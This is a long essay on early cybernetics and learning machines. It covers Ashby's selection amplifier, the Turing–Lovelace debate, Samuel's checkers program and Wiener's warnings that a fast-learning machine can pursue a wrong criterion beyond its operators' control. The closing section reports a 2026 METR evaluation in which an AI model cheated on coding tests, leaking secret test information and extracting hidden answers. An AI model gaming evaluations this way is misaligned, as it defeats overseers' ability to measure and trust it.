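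The entropy a machine must produce in order to learn can be very small. Rolf Landauer of IBM argued in 1961 that erasing one binary digit must release a minimum amount of heat. Reducing four equally likely settings to one removes two binary digits of uncertainty. At room temperature, the minimum heat for this is about 6 × 10^−21 joules. The homeostat's relays and valves used far more energy. The second law requires a learning machine to have a power supply, but it hardly limits what the machine can learn.

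Von Foerster also argued that a system can use disorder from its environment. He described light cubes with magnets glued to their faces, shaken together in a box. If every magnet's north pole faces outward, the cubes repel each other and no structure forms. If north faces outward on three faces that meet at one corner and south faces outward on the other three, the cubes join into an elaborate structure. He called this "order from noise". The shaking supplies variety, like the random redrawing in the homeostat. The magnets determine which arrangements last, and a person has to choose their orientation before gluing them on.

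### Order and improvement

To measure order, von Foerster used Claude Shannon's redundancy,

*R* = 1 − *H*/*H*_max,

where *H* is the uncertainty about the system's state and *H*_max is the highest value it could have. *R* is 0 for complete disorder and 1 for perfect order, and a system is self-organizing while *R* rises. This can happen because *H* falls or because *H*_max grows, for instance when a system takes in new elements and keeps them in order. In a handout from 1961 that Principia Cybernetica Web quotes, Ashby accepted only the first case, because *H*_max can grow only if someone redefines the system.

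The machine with four settings is self-organizing by this measure only if one describes it in a certain way. The next table gives its redundancy first for the four settings, then for a coarser description that records only whether the result is wanted.

| Trial | Chance of a wanted result | *R* for the four settings | *R* for wanted or unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.06 | 0.01 |
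| 5 | 76% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Between the first trial and the second, order falls in the coarse description but rises in the other. In the coarse description, the machine is fairly predictable at first because it usually fails, and it becomes less predictable when success and failure are almost equally likely. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Carlos Gershenson and Francis Heylighen show more generally that the same system can appear self-organizing or self-disorganizing at different levels of description.

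The chance of a wanted result rises throughout, whichever description one uses. But redundancy cannot replace the criterion as a test of improvement, because the third column would be exactly the same if the machine searched for one particular bad setting and kept it.

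## Whether a machine can outdo its designer

If a person wrote the fixed rule that governs every change in a machine, that person seems to deserve some credit for whatever the machine achieves. Some critics went further and argued that a machine's abilities cannot exceed its designer's, because it makes only the selections that the designer built into it. Ashby stated this objection in the 1956 paper reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*.

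The objection is hard to dismiss. A machine's good chess move follows from its program, its starting state and any outside input. The designer chose the first two. If the outside input was only noise, it was no more likely to favour a good move than a bad one, so whatever made the machine play the good move must lie in the designer's work.

The claim that a machine cannot outdo its designer can be about ability or about credit. A desk calculator multiplies faster than the engineer who built it, so a serious claim about ability has to concern judgement rather than speed. Someone who accepts that a machine has better judgement than its designer may still give the designer all the credit.

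The objection clearly holds for a chess computer whose programmer explicitly lists every good move. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* says such a computer can be no better than its designer. The entry contrasts it with a computer that works out more alternatives than the programmer could, remembers its successes and failures better, and decides faster. This second computer combines speed with learning, and the early writers disagreed mainly about what learning could add.

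### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

Ada Lovelace gave the best-known version of the objection in the 1840s, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Turing quoted her in 1950 as writing that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. He noticed that she did not write "only". The later slogan that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do is a stronger claim than hers.

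Turing first replied to the view that a machine's intelligence merely reflects its creator's in his 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery". He compared it to the view that a teacher should get the credit for a pupil's discoveries. He argued that a teacher would be pleased that the teaching had worked, but would not claim the results without having communicated them to the pupil. The teacher might foresee broadly what the pupil would do, but not the details.

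This reply is about whether a machine or its designer deserves credit for a result. It offers a usable test, which is whether the designer had already communicated the result to the machine. By this test, Turing's own large P-type machine does not deserve the credit, because he worked out its table before he trained it.

In 1950 Turing returned to Lovelace's objection, starting from a comment by the physicist Douglas Hartree. Hartree thought her remark left open whether someone could build equipment that would "think for itself" or learn, although the machines of the time did not seem able to. Turing agreed and added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine. If any digital machine can learn, then in a sense the Analytical Engine could have done so too, whatever Babbage knew about it.

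Turing then considered the complaint that a machine can never take us by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he calculated carelessly what they would do. A critic could answer that this reflects on Turing, not on the machine. His better point was that people tend to assume, wrongly, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. A designer can write every line of a program without knowing what it will do after a million steps.

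Surprise is a weak test of achievement, though. Turing mentions a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. The program's output was unpredictable, but it did nothing better than Turing could.

He also compared minds to atomic piles. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds are like the small pile and produce less than one idea for each idea they receive, while a few produce a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be like the large pile, and admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument that it could.

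### Ashby's mechanical chess-player

Claude Shannon wrote in the February 1950 issue of Scientific American that a chess machine might well defeat the person who programmed it. He added that a sufficiently annoyed designer could easily change the program to make it play worse. He thought the machine's main weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes.

Ashby wanted a machine without that weakness. By 1951 he was writing in his journals about "super chess" and treating both chess and evolution under the heading "information amplifier", according to the journal index in the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive's *Chess*. He published the argument in 1952 as "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*.

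Ashby chose the word "outplay" deliberately. He set aside machines that win by looking further ahead than their designers, because such wins prove little. If the designer can see three moves ahead, the machine must also stop at three. It then has to evaluate the positions it reaches, and it outplays the designer only if its evaluations are better than the ones the designer could have put into it.

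His scheme has these parts.

1. The designer gives the machine the rules of chess and a way to recognise a win or a loss.
2. A random source supplies moves, and ways of valuing positions, including some that the designer could not have thought of.
3. The machine plays games with them.
4. It keeps the variations that lead to wins and drops those that lead to losses.

After enough games, the machine's valuations should reflect what wins against its opponents, whether or not the designer knows why. Conant (1981), in *Mechanisms of Intelligence*, his edition of Ashby's papers, connects the article with the argument from design, which infers a divine maker from the supposedly obvious premise that a thing cannot show more design than its maker put into it. Conant reads Ashby as answering that the machine's true designer consists of its builder and the environment that sends it information.

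The argument depends on a game whose complete theory the designer does not know. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, contrasts noughts and crosses, where a player can consider every possibility, with chess and checkers, which he finds interesting because they have no complete theory. A designer can build perfect play into a machine for noughts and crosses, so learning cannot improve on it, but in chess the valuations are incomplete. Shannon made much the same point in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), writing that the proper procedure for such problems involves something like judgement and considerable trial and error.

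A dispute from the same year shows that designers were unsure what made a good valuation. The psychiatrist Eliot Slater had collected statistics on mobility, the number of moves open to each side, and found that greater mobility went with winning. MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing were among those who responded in *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*. Turing warned that a measure which accompanies success in normal play may be a poor goal. He compared pursuing it to studying the laundry of successful men and concluding that the way to get ahead is to send many shirts to the wash. Slater replied that an advantage in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of strategic advantage, so it could hardly be a mere by-product.

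Neither man could prove his case by argument. A machine of Ashby's kind could try different weights for mobility and keep the ones that won, whichever man its designer agreed with. But Stumpers and the former world champion Max Euwe doubted that even Shannon's complicated machine would play better than an average club player.

### The debate at the Macy conference

Ashby presented the chess-player at the ninth Macy conference, in New York in March 1952. Two engineers there questioned the role he had given to chance. Julian Bigelow, who had helped write the 1943 paper about purpose, objected that randomness adds no information. Jerome Wiesner of MIT objected that the machine could just as well go through the possibilities systematically.

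Bigelow was right about the random source, as Ashby's own 1956 paper illustrates. A child doodling with 50 letters and signs might by chance write cos²*x* + sin²*x* = 1, which has 13 symbols. There are 50^13, or about 2^73, sequences of that length, so 73 binary digits are enough to encode the equation. If the left and right turns of colliding air molecules are read as binary digits, every cubic centimetre of air produces the correct equation more than a hundred thousand times a second, but it produces the false variations just as readily. Ashby wrote that as the child learns mathematics, it stops producing the false variations and becomes less productive but more selective.

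The noise therefore contains every answer but does not help to pick the right one. A random source produces the most information possible in Shannon's sense, because each symbol is unpredictable, but none of that information is about which equations are true or which moves win.

Bigelow's point holds against a machine that simply plays at random, but not against Ashby's, which also receives the results of its games. If each game ends in a win or a loss, the result can supply up to one bit of information about which strategies are good. The machine needs at least four bits to pick out the best of 16 strategies, and it can get them from the games even though the noise supplies none. Ashby gave essentially the same answer in print, where he treated the environment as sharing in the design.

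Wiesner's objection is right in a different way, because a systematic search will cover any finite list of strategies that a random source would eventually cover, and will do so without repeating itself. Turing had discussed the same choice in 1950, using the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only such number is 81. A search that counts upward from 51 reaches it on the 31st trial, while one that draws from the 149 candidates at random, with repeats, needs 149 trials on average. The example favours the systematic method, although Turing used it to introduce the advantages of the random one.

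Turing preferred random search because a systematic search may have to go through an enormous block without any solutions. If 100 of 1,000 strategies are good and all of them are at the end of the list, a systematic search takes 901 trials to find one, while random draws take ten on average. Random search can repeat trials, but this matters little when there are many solutions, and Turing expected a learning machine to have many satisfactory ways of behaving. Ashby also seems to have preferred random search, which a 1954 entry in the *Design* index of the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive describes as "more general".

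Ashby also had a philosophical reason to want a random source. If the selecting part of a machine supplies all the variations it tries, a critic can argue that they all come from the designer, who built that part. In 1956 he proposed to rule out this objection by connecting the machine to "a noisy vacuum tube say". The tube would supply endless variety until the machine reached the desired condition, and the machine would then block the noise.

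A systematic search takes the choice of trials out of the designer's hands almost as much as the tube does. Someone can write a short rule for listing a billion strategies without looking at them, let alone judging them. Turing remarked that an observer can't normally tell a machine with a random element from one that takes its choices from the digits of π. Those digits are determined, but nobody who used them to choose chess strategies would know beforehand which would win.

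So Ashby's machine needs a supply of candidates that the designer has not already judged, but they don't have to come from chance. Wiesner's list would provide them. Wiesner's machine would still have to keep the strategies that win and discard the rest, and if it did, it too could outplay its designer. His objection changes how the machine generates its trials, but it doesn't refute Ashby's conclusion.

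### The selection amplifier

In 1956 Ashby generalised the argument beyond chess. He imagined a medieval engineer, familiar with levers, cogs and pulleys, who declares that no machine can amplify a man's power because nobody can get more work out of a machine than he puts in. Yet a modern stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal. Lifting the coal into the furnace takes a little energy, and burning it releases a lot. Energy is conserved in both stages, but the amounts can differ because the energy in the coal does not come from the stoker's muscles.

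Ashby thought a designer could use a small amount of selection to produce a much larger amount. A gardener who wants to separate stones from soil chooses a sieve, which separates them without his having to pick out each stone. Similarly, the directors of a large firm appoint a personnel manager, who then selects the staff.

A *selection amplifier* is a device that chooses among far more possibilities than its designer chose among in building it. To measure this, Ashby counted selection in bits, so that a choice among *N* equally likely possibilities is log₂ *N* bits. He gave the example of a man who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. The man decides on Green, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number in a directory of 50,000, a selection of

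log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits.

Both selected the same plumber, but from different sets. One bit of selection led directly to 15.6 bits, which Ashby counted as amplification.

Ashby concluded that we can build a system "whose selectivity, and therefore whose intelligence, exceeds that of its designer". But greater selectivity does not establish greater intelligence. A gardener who picks one of four sieves makes a two-bit selection, and the sieve may then accept or reject a thousand lumps, one bit each. By Ashby's measure the sieve is a powerful amplifier, yet the gardener could have sorted every lump himself, given the time. The number of bits measures how many possibilities a device has excluded, and it can be large even when the designer would find the task easy.

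The chess-playing machine is a better example because it is supposed to find valuations that its designer could not have supplied even with unlimited patience. When a goal is easy to recognise but hard to reach, as checkmate is, the machine may make a large selection that its designer could not.

### Where the extra selection comes from

In the telephone example, the secretary makes 14.6 bits more selection than her employer. The extra bits come from the directory, where the telephone company has already matched 50,000 names with 50,000 numbers, so the secretary only has to find the right line.

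Without the directory, she must ring the numbers one after another until she reaches Green the plumber. That takes about 25,000 calls on average, or 52 working days at a minute per call and eight hours a day. She makes the same 15.6-bit selection, but the information now comes from the people who answer. Green is equally likely to be anywhere in her list, so his position carries 15.6 bits, and each call reveals about 0.0006 bits on average.

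The stoker's coal therefore corresponds to the directory, or to the answers of thousands of strangers. Ashby attributed his amplifier's driving power to the tendency of systems to move toward equilibrium. But if coin tosses had decided which results count as wanted, the same tendency could make the machine settle on something useless.

Ashby was more cautious in his private notes than in the paper. In a 1952 summary, now in the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive, he put the homeostat's amplification factor below one and added, "but I was the first to point this out". A rough count makes his figure plausible. The homeostat chooses among 390,625 combinations, or about 18.6 bits, and a builder who makes 19 independent yes-or-no decisions about the parts has already selected more than that.

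According to another summary, from 1955, a machine requires only as much design as is needed "to get it selected from what is available". A buyer who picks one of two computers in a shop makes a one-bit selection, however many parts the computers contain, but a person who had to specify every part would have to make a vastly larger selection. The machine therefore contains no fixed quantity of design, as Ashby also observes in his note, and the amplification factor must not be fixed either. The man with the plumbing problem made a one-bit choice because he knew just two plumbers. If he had known 16, the same call would have required a four-bit choice.

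In the same year he noted that briefing a deputy takes the same capacity as doing the job oneself. This seems to contradict the amplifier, since a secretary who needs a full briefing saves her employer no work, but the two notes are compatible if the deputy has another source of information. The man can say only "Green" because the directory supplies the rest, and the chess designer can provide only the rules because the games supply the rest.

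The notes also address credit. In 1953 Ashby considered a designer who is only partly responsible for a machine, and asked whether "partly" could mean a definite fraction. He thought it could only if no variety is lost between the inputs and the finished machine. Variety is lost, for example, when the designer starts a chess-playing machine with one of two valuations and long play leads from either to the same final valuation. Nobody can then tell from the finished machine which one the designer chose, and no definite share of the result can be assigned to that choice. Turing's test is easier to apply because it requires only a record of what the designer communicated.

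This selection takes many trials. Suppose a random source proposes 1,000 valuations for the chess-player, of which 999 win half their games against the designer and one wins 60%. The machine plays 100 games with each, ignoring draws, and keeps those that win at least 60. This takes 100,000 games, or about six and a half years at the pace of Samuel's checkers program. On average, about 28 of the 999 will pass by luck, and the good one has only a slightly better than even chance of passing. If the machine then plays another 400 games with each survivor and requires 220 wins, fewer than one of the lucky ones will remain on average.

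The machine thus needs many games to reach better judgement, and it needs even more if it discards too many moves. Ashby noted in 1951 that eliminating wrong moves at chess "may eliminate too much", and a machine that drops every move from a lost game would certainly discard many good ones. By 1961 he was noting in his journal, according to the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive, that knowledge of the goal, and especially of intermediate goals, can cut the time of a search "fabulously". But if the designer supplies the intermediate goals, more of the result comes from the designer.

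### Programs that did better than their makers

For many years, Samuel's checkers program was the standard example of a machine outdoing its designer, although Samuel gave no score for his own games against it. By Turing's test, Samuel and the program share the credit, because he gave the program its features but did not know the weights it arrived at.

Conant mentions that while he was editing Ashby's papers, a computer program beat the world backgammon champion. The program was Hans Berliner's BKG 9.8, which won a short match against Luigi Villa in 1979. Conant thought the news would have delighted Ashby, but the win is poor evidence for Ashby's mechanism, because Berliner had written the program's valuations himself and acknowledged that it had lucky dice rolls.

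TD-Gammon, a later backgammon program, fits the argument much better. Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained it in the early 1990s. It was a network that began with random weights and learned by playing against itself. It came close to the level of the best human players, and some experts changed how they played certain opening rolls after studying its choices. Tesauro could not have given the program those choices, since the experts had preferred other moves. The strongest versions also used some look-ahead and features that people had devised.

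AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies selection by results to computer programs. People supply a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs each candidate program and scores it. Language models propose changes to the program, and the system keeps promising versions in a database and draws on them for further changes.

AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) with complex entries that uses 48 multiplications. The ordinary method uses 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that uses seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method is easy to check without trusting AlphaEvolve, by expanding the 48 products and comparing the 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones. Later in 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas,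 Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published an equivalent method that does not need complex numbers.

The record applies only to methods that do not assume *ab* equals *ba*. Older methods that do assume this use as few as 46 multiplications. The assumption is true of ordinary numbers but not of matrices, so those methods, unlike Strassen's, cannot multiply large matrices by splitting them into blocks.

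The selection went through several stages, much as Ashby had described. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searched for the 48 products, rather than searching for them directly. Its designers had written only the starting version of that program and the evaluator. They could recognise a correct method with 48 multiplications but did not have one, so in this case the objection fails as a claim about ability.

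AlphaEvolve's variations differ greatly from the output of a noisy vacuum tube, though. Its language models learned from a vast amount of human-written text and code, so their proposals already reflect what tends to work. Some of the credit for the result presumably belongs to the people who wrote that material, even though most of them never heard of the problem. Google DeepMind also tested a version without the evolutionary part, in which the models received the same starting program every time and could not build on earlier successes. It did markedly worse, so what the models learned in training does not alone explain the results.

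Better proposals also reduce the number of trials needed. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that also combined a language model with an evaluator, typically used millions of samples from its model. Google DeepMind reported that thousands were enough for AlphaEvolve, which used stronger models and included more information in each request.

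## Who sets the criterion and what happens when it is wrong

If a machine can find moves that its designer could not have found, the designer also cannot check in advance everything that his criterion will lead to. According to the general argument, results that meet the criterion become more frequent, whether or not the machine's makers wanted them. For example, Samuel's program would have learned to lose its pieces if he had reversed the sign of its fixed term for piece advantage.

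Norbert Wiener took up this problem in a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959. *Science* printed the lecture in May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*.

### Wiener on speed and control

Wiener rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He thought machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this may make them both effective and dangerous. Many people took the common belief to mean that they could always interrupt a machine or change its policy, so they dismissed the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind.

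He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But understanding it may take them longer than the machine takes to finish its task, and by then their criticism is useless. Similarly, a car may hit a wall before its driver can react.

An off switch does not solve this problem, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared an operator who lacks this knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position.

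Wiener used game-playing machines to explain why learning makes this worse. The simplest kind scores each legal move with fixed weights, so its opponents find its play rigid. A learning machine also periodically stops playing to review the record of past games and work out which weights best fit the wins. Tricks that once beat it may then stop working. Samuel's program made most of its corrections during play. Wiener accepted Samuel's claim that such a program could outplay its programmer, and concluded that its maker no longer had completely effective control of it.

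He also divided policy choices into levels. Strategy is above tactics, followed by the considerations behind the strategy, and then the question of how much of the past is still relevant. He saw no definite limit to the number of levels machines might reach. As a machine takes over more of them, its designer understands less about how it makes its decisions.

### The wrong purpose

The criterion is easy to state for checkers, because the rules define a win. Wiener thought it quite likely that people would also use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, where someone has to write the rules for victory. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's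 survival to win on points.

Wiener's other example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It might bankrupt its owner by filling his warehouse with unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

For example, suppose each bottle costs 5 cents to make and sells for 8 cents, and the owner can sell at most 6,000 a day. The machine's criterion is the number of bottles it makes.

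| Bottles made per day | Bottles sold per day | Daily profit | Unsold bottles after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $120 | 0 |
| 6,000 | 6,000 | $180 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 6,000 | $80 | 360,000 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | −$20 | 720,000 |

The machine's score and the owner's profit rise together up to 6,000 bottles a day, so a trial run in this range would not reveal that the criterion is wrong. Above 6,000, the score keeps rising while the profit falls. The faulty criterion would do no harm if the machine stayed at 5,000, but a machine that keeps improving its score will eventually pass 6,000.

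The damage also depends on how soon the owner notices. If he stops the factory after a week at 10,000 bottles a day, he has 28,000 unsold bottles instead of 720,000. A factory with ten times the daily surplus would reach 720,000 in 18 days.

Wiener compared such machines to magic that grants wishes literally. In Goethe's story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water without telling it when to stop, and he nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 without ruling out any way of getting it, and he receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. For machines too fast to correct, Wiener advised making sure beforehand that the purpose built into them is the one people actually want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

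The advice is hard to follow. The father could have added that his son must not die, but he would have had to think of this beforehand, along with every other unacceptable way to get £200. A criterion was attractive because the designer would not have to foresee every situation, but Wiener's examples suggest that the designer still has to foresee the ways a machine could meet the criterion without producing the result he wants.

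In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener built the criterion into his definition of learning. A system turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some principle, and it learns if it adjusts this principle so that its performance tends to improve by a "criterion of merit". This is close to the general argument that a machine can improve its outputs toward a built-in criterion. The definition does not require a good criterion, so a factory that adjusted itself to overproduce would still count as learning if its criterion rewarded output.

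In the book, Wiener also asked whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, whom he created. Wiener thought this could be a real contest only if God was less than omnipotent. An inventor who plays against his own learning machine is also a limited creator, and may well lose. Losing at checkers does no harm, because he wanted a strong opponent. In a passage quoted by Brain Pickings, Wiener turned to harder cases, in which people hand a decision to "an inexorable magic or an inexorable machine" and must ask it the right questions in advance.

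### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either those the programmer specified or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who denied this must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

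In Wiener's example, the bottle factory does exactly what its programmer specified, and the owner goes bankrupt because the specification differs from what he wanted. This can happen even if the machine has no will, so Samuel's reply could be entirely correct without removing the danger.

The reply is stronger against another of Wiener's comparisons. Wiener wrote that slave owners want their slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He thought that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master, and that Butler's prophecy came nearer as machines became more capable. But the Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him. If a machine has only the intentions its programmer specified and those it derives from them, the comparison does not show why it would try to dominate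 anyone.

Samuel and Wiener could both accept that a machine's goals come from its programmer, but they disagreed about how much control this gives the programmer. Samuel treated the intentions a machine derives as the programmer's own because they follow from his rules. Wiener thought that a programmer might not understand what followed from his rules until it was too late to interfere.

Samuel's checkers program had already shown the problem in a harmless form. In some endings it made moves that were good according to the scores Samuel had specified, but never finished off an opponent it was beating. The program had no will of its own, as Samuel said, yet it was not doing what he intended. He could correct the scores because a game of checkers is slow and the failure did no damage.

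Wiener and Samuel also disagreed about where to put the blame, though less than it might appear. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness", which is a human failing. Samuel (1981) returned to the dispute when the mathematician P. R. Masani asked him to comment on an earlier paper of Wiener's. He approved of a passage describing the danger of machines as a material embodiment of people's own stupidity and shortcomings. But he thought that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation, and that Wiener's fears had turned out largely unjustified. In another draft, Samuel complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for man's failings.

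Twenty years without a disaster is some evidence for Samuel's view, but it is a weak test of Wiener's warning because few computers of that period both learned from experience and made important decisions faster than people could check them.

### McCulloch's machines that learn the rules from each other

If a criterion fixed in advance can be wrong, a designer might prefer to leave some of the machine's goals open. The American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch had described such machines in September 1952. In *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, he asked how machines could form a society in which their conduct serves ends created by their association. He made clear that he was studying how values arise, and that science cannot determine which values are good.

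McCulloch imagined up to a hundred machines that can call each other up and play chess. Each has one feedback circuit that makes it seek a game and another that makes it try to win. He distinguished three kinds of machine by how they come to follow the rules.

- A *virtuous* machine has its parts connected so that it can only make legal moves.
- A *moral* machine has the rules in its program.
- An *ethical* machine starts without the rules. Its opponents stop playing when it breaks them, and it works out from this what the rules must be.

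McCulloch based the learning itself on Ashby's principle that success leaves an internal state unchanged and failure disrupts it. He added a memory of which actions led to which results, and cited an estimate that this memory would need about 10^13 bits.

All three kinds of machine may play chess equally well, but only the ethical machine can learn checkers or Go if the other machines play those instead. The drawback is that it can never establish the rules with certainty. For example, it will infer that a player may not move two pieces at once, until an opponent castles. If its opponents cheat consistently, it will treat the cheating as part of the rules.

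In McCulloch's scheme, the designer doesn't have to write the rules, because the other players hold the criterion for a legal move and apply it by staying in the game or leaving. But if those players cheat, the machine learns to cheat by the same process that would otherwise have made it honest.

The scheme also keeps two goals that the designer fixes in advance, to play and to win. McCulloch thought he had assumed too much. If opponents also quit when a beginner makes too many losing moves, the beginner can learn what winning is, and the designer only needs to build in the goal of continuing to play.

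McCulloch raised another difficulty with writing down a criterion. He reported that rats deprived of both food and sex prefer food to sex, sex to avoiding a shock, and avoiding a shock to food. No score can represent these circular preferences, because each option would need a higher score than the next, and the last a higher score than the first. He showed that a network of six nerve cells could produce such preferences.

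A machine that followed such preferences could move from food to avoiding shocks, then to sex, and then back to food. Each change would count as an improvement, yet the third would return the machine to where it started. Premise 2 of the general argument requires only a rule that marks results as wanted or unwanted. If "wanted" means "better than the last result", the rule must also put all the results in a consistent order. Otherwise the machine can cycle through the same results forever, with each one counted as better than the last.

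McCulloch did not build these machines, and he warned that his analysis covered only two players. With three, any two can combine against the third.

### Pask's growing threads

Gordon Pask built networks that grew in a metal salt solution without a plan of their final form, and he described them at the Chicago symposium of May 1959. His *The Natural History of Networks* (1960) explains how they worked. Electrodes dip into a solution of ferrous sulphate. Each electrode connects to an amplifier, and all the amplifiers share a supply of current.

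1. An amplifier stores energy and from time to time releases it through its electrode as a pulse, which Pask called a trial.
2. Where direct current passes between two electrodes, a metal thread grows along the path of the strongest current. It conducts far better than the solution, so later signals tend to follow it and can set off trials at other amplifiers.
3. Acidity around the thread tends to dissolve it, so it lasts only while it carries enough current.
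4. An amplifier that makes too many trials runs down the supply near it and becomes less effective for a while.

The threads change where the current flows, and the current determines where new threads grow. Pask described a thread that had forked toward two electrodes. When it broke, both branches grew back, even though one electrode was now switched off. Without the old thread, the current would have built only one branch. The network's earlier growth thus served as a memory, although Pask had not given it a separate memory unit.

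To train a network, Pask connected it to an environment and decided which stable relations between the two he wanted. He then increased the total supply of current whenever the network achieved one of them. Pask described this reward as permission to develop. The network could grow more thread and bring in more amplifiers, but the reward did not specify where or how. Bush and Mosteller's rewards, by contrast, make a particular response more probable.

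He expected the rest to happen through a kind of natural selection. More current lets the threads that are active at the time develop further, while unused threads dissolve. Like Minsky's 1951 machine, the network reinforces everything that has just been active, whether or not it helped.

Pask claimed that a network could grow its own sense organs. A thread is slightly sensitive to vibration, acidity and many other disturbances. If the trainer rewards the network for responding to one of them, the part that happens to respond can grow into a specialised receptor.

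When the chairman asked whether he had tried such stimuli, Pask said that he had made an ear and a magnetic receptor. The ear could tell a sound of about 50 cycles per second from one of about 100. It was a gap in the threads, with fine fibres that resonated at the sound's frequency. Training took about half a day. Once the network could detect sound at all, it learned more quickly to distinguish the two frequencies.

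If this is accurate, the network formed a sound receptor that nobody had given it, whereas Samuel's program could only choose features from a list. But Pask said he could offer only a "qualitative assertion". He gave no number of trials, error rate or number of failed networks, and he did not compare the network with one that received the same current regardless of its responses. The result is therefore evidence that such a receptor can form, but much weaker evidence that the reward caused it.

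### Whether the criterion has gone

Pask left the structure of the network open, but he still decided what it should do. Bastin, a questioner from Cambridge, asked whether the sense organ was more than an illustration. Pask replied that the trainer rewards the network for building anything that acts as a sense organ, not for assembling component A and component B. The trainer therefore holds the criterion, and as with Turing's P-type machine, the network satisfies premise 2 only if the trainer counts as part of the system.

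Pask reported that an adaptive teaching machine could replace the human trainer, much as Turing had wanted to program his teaching policies. The criterion is then built into the equipment again, and the designer of the teaching machine has to choose it correctly.

Pask went further and described a trainer who has no fixed list of wanted results. He compared this trainer to a natural historian, who deals with a network as one might train an elephant or hold a conversation, and changes his view of what matters as he goes. The natural historian looks for actions that make the network respond predictably, and rewards the network when he finds one. Pask observed that the process is symmetrical, because a predictable response rewards the natural historian too.

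Pask's 1961 paper gives a reason for working this way. An experimenter often does not know beforehand which questions will be relevant, which Pask called structural uncertainty. A child psychologist, for example, has to follow the child's attention from building blocks to toy cars. A designer observing his own automaton has no such uncertainty, because he knows what each part does. A growing network is more like the child, because what is being organised changes as the network grows. A criterion written for its current parts may therefore not apply to later ones.

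But a changing criterion makes improvement hard to judge. If the trainer rewards responses to sound in the morning and to magnets in the afternoon, the network may lose in the afternoon what it gained in the morning. We could say that it produced wanted outputs more often only if we specified which period's criterion we were using.

In Pask's own mathematics, the natural historian always prefers the way of describing the network that gives the largest number of consistent exchanges with it. This fixed criterion is more general than "tell 50 cycles from 100" and leaves more to be settled during training. It can also be wrong, since a network might respond predictably and still be of no use to anyone.

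McCulloch and Pask both still relied on a criterion, but McCulloch left most of it to the other players, while Pask left it to a trainer who could revise it. Pask's arrangement has an advantage over the bottle factory, because a trainer who stays involved can revise the criterion before the warehouse is full. This works only if the trainer can tell what he is rewarding, and Pask expected that an outside scientific observer would almost never know which variables the network was sensing. If the 100-cycle tone were always the louder one, for instance, a trainer might believe he had taught a network to recognise pitch when it was responding to loudness.

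### Two scores for the same work

A recent test of an AI model shows, with measurements, how far a score can depart from what its makers meant. In June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

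The model often cheated, which METR defined as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of software.

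The estimate therefore depended on what METR did with these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

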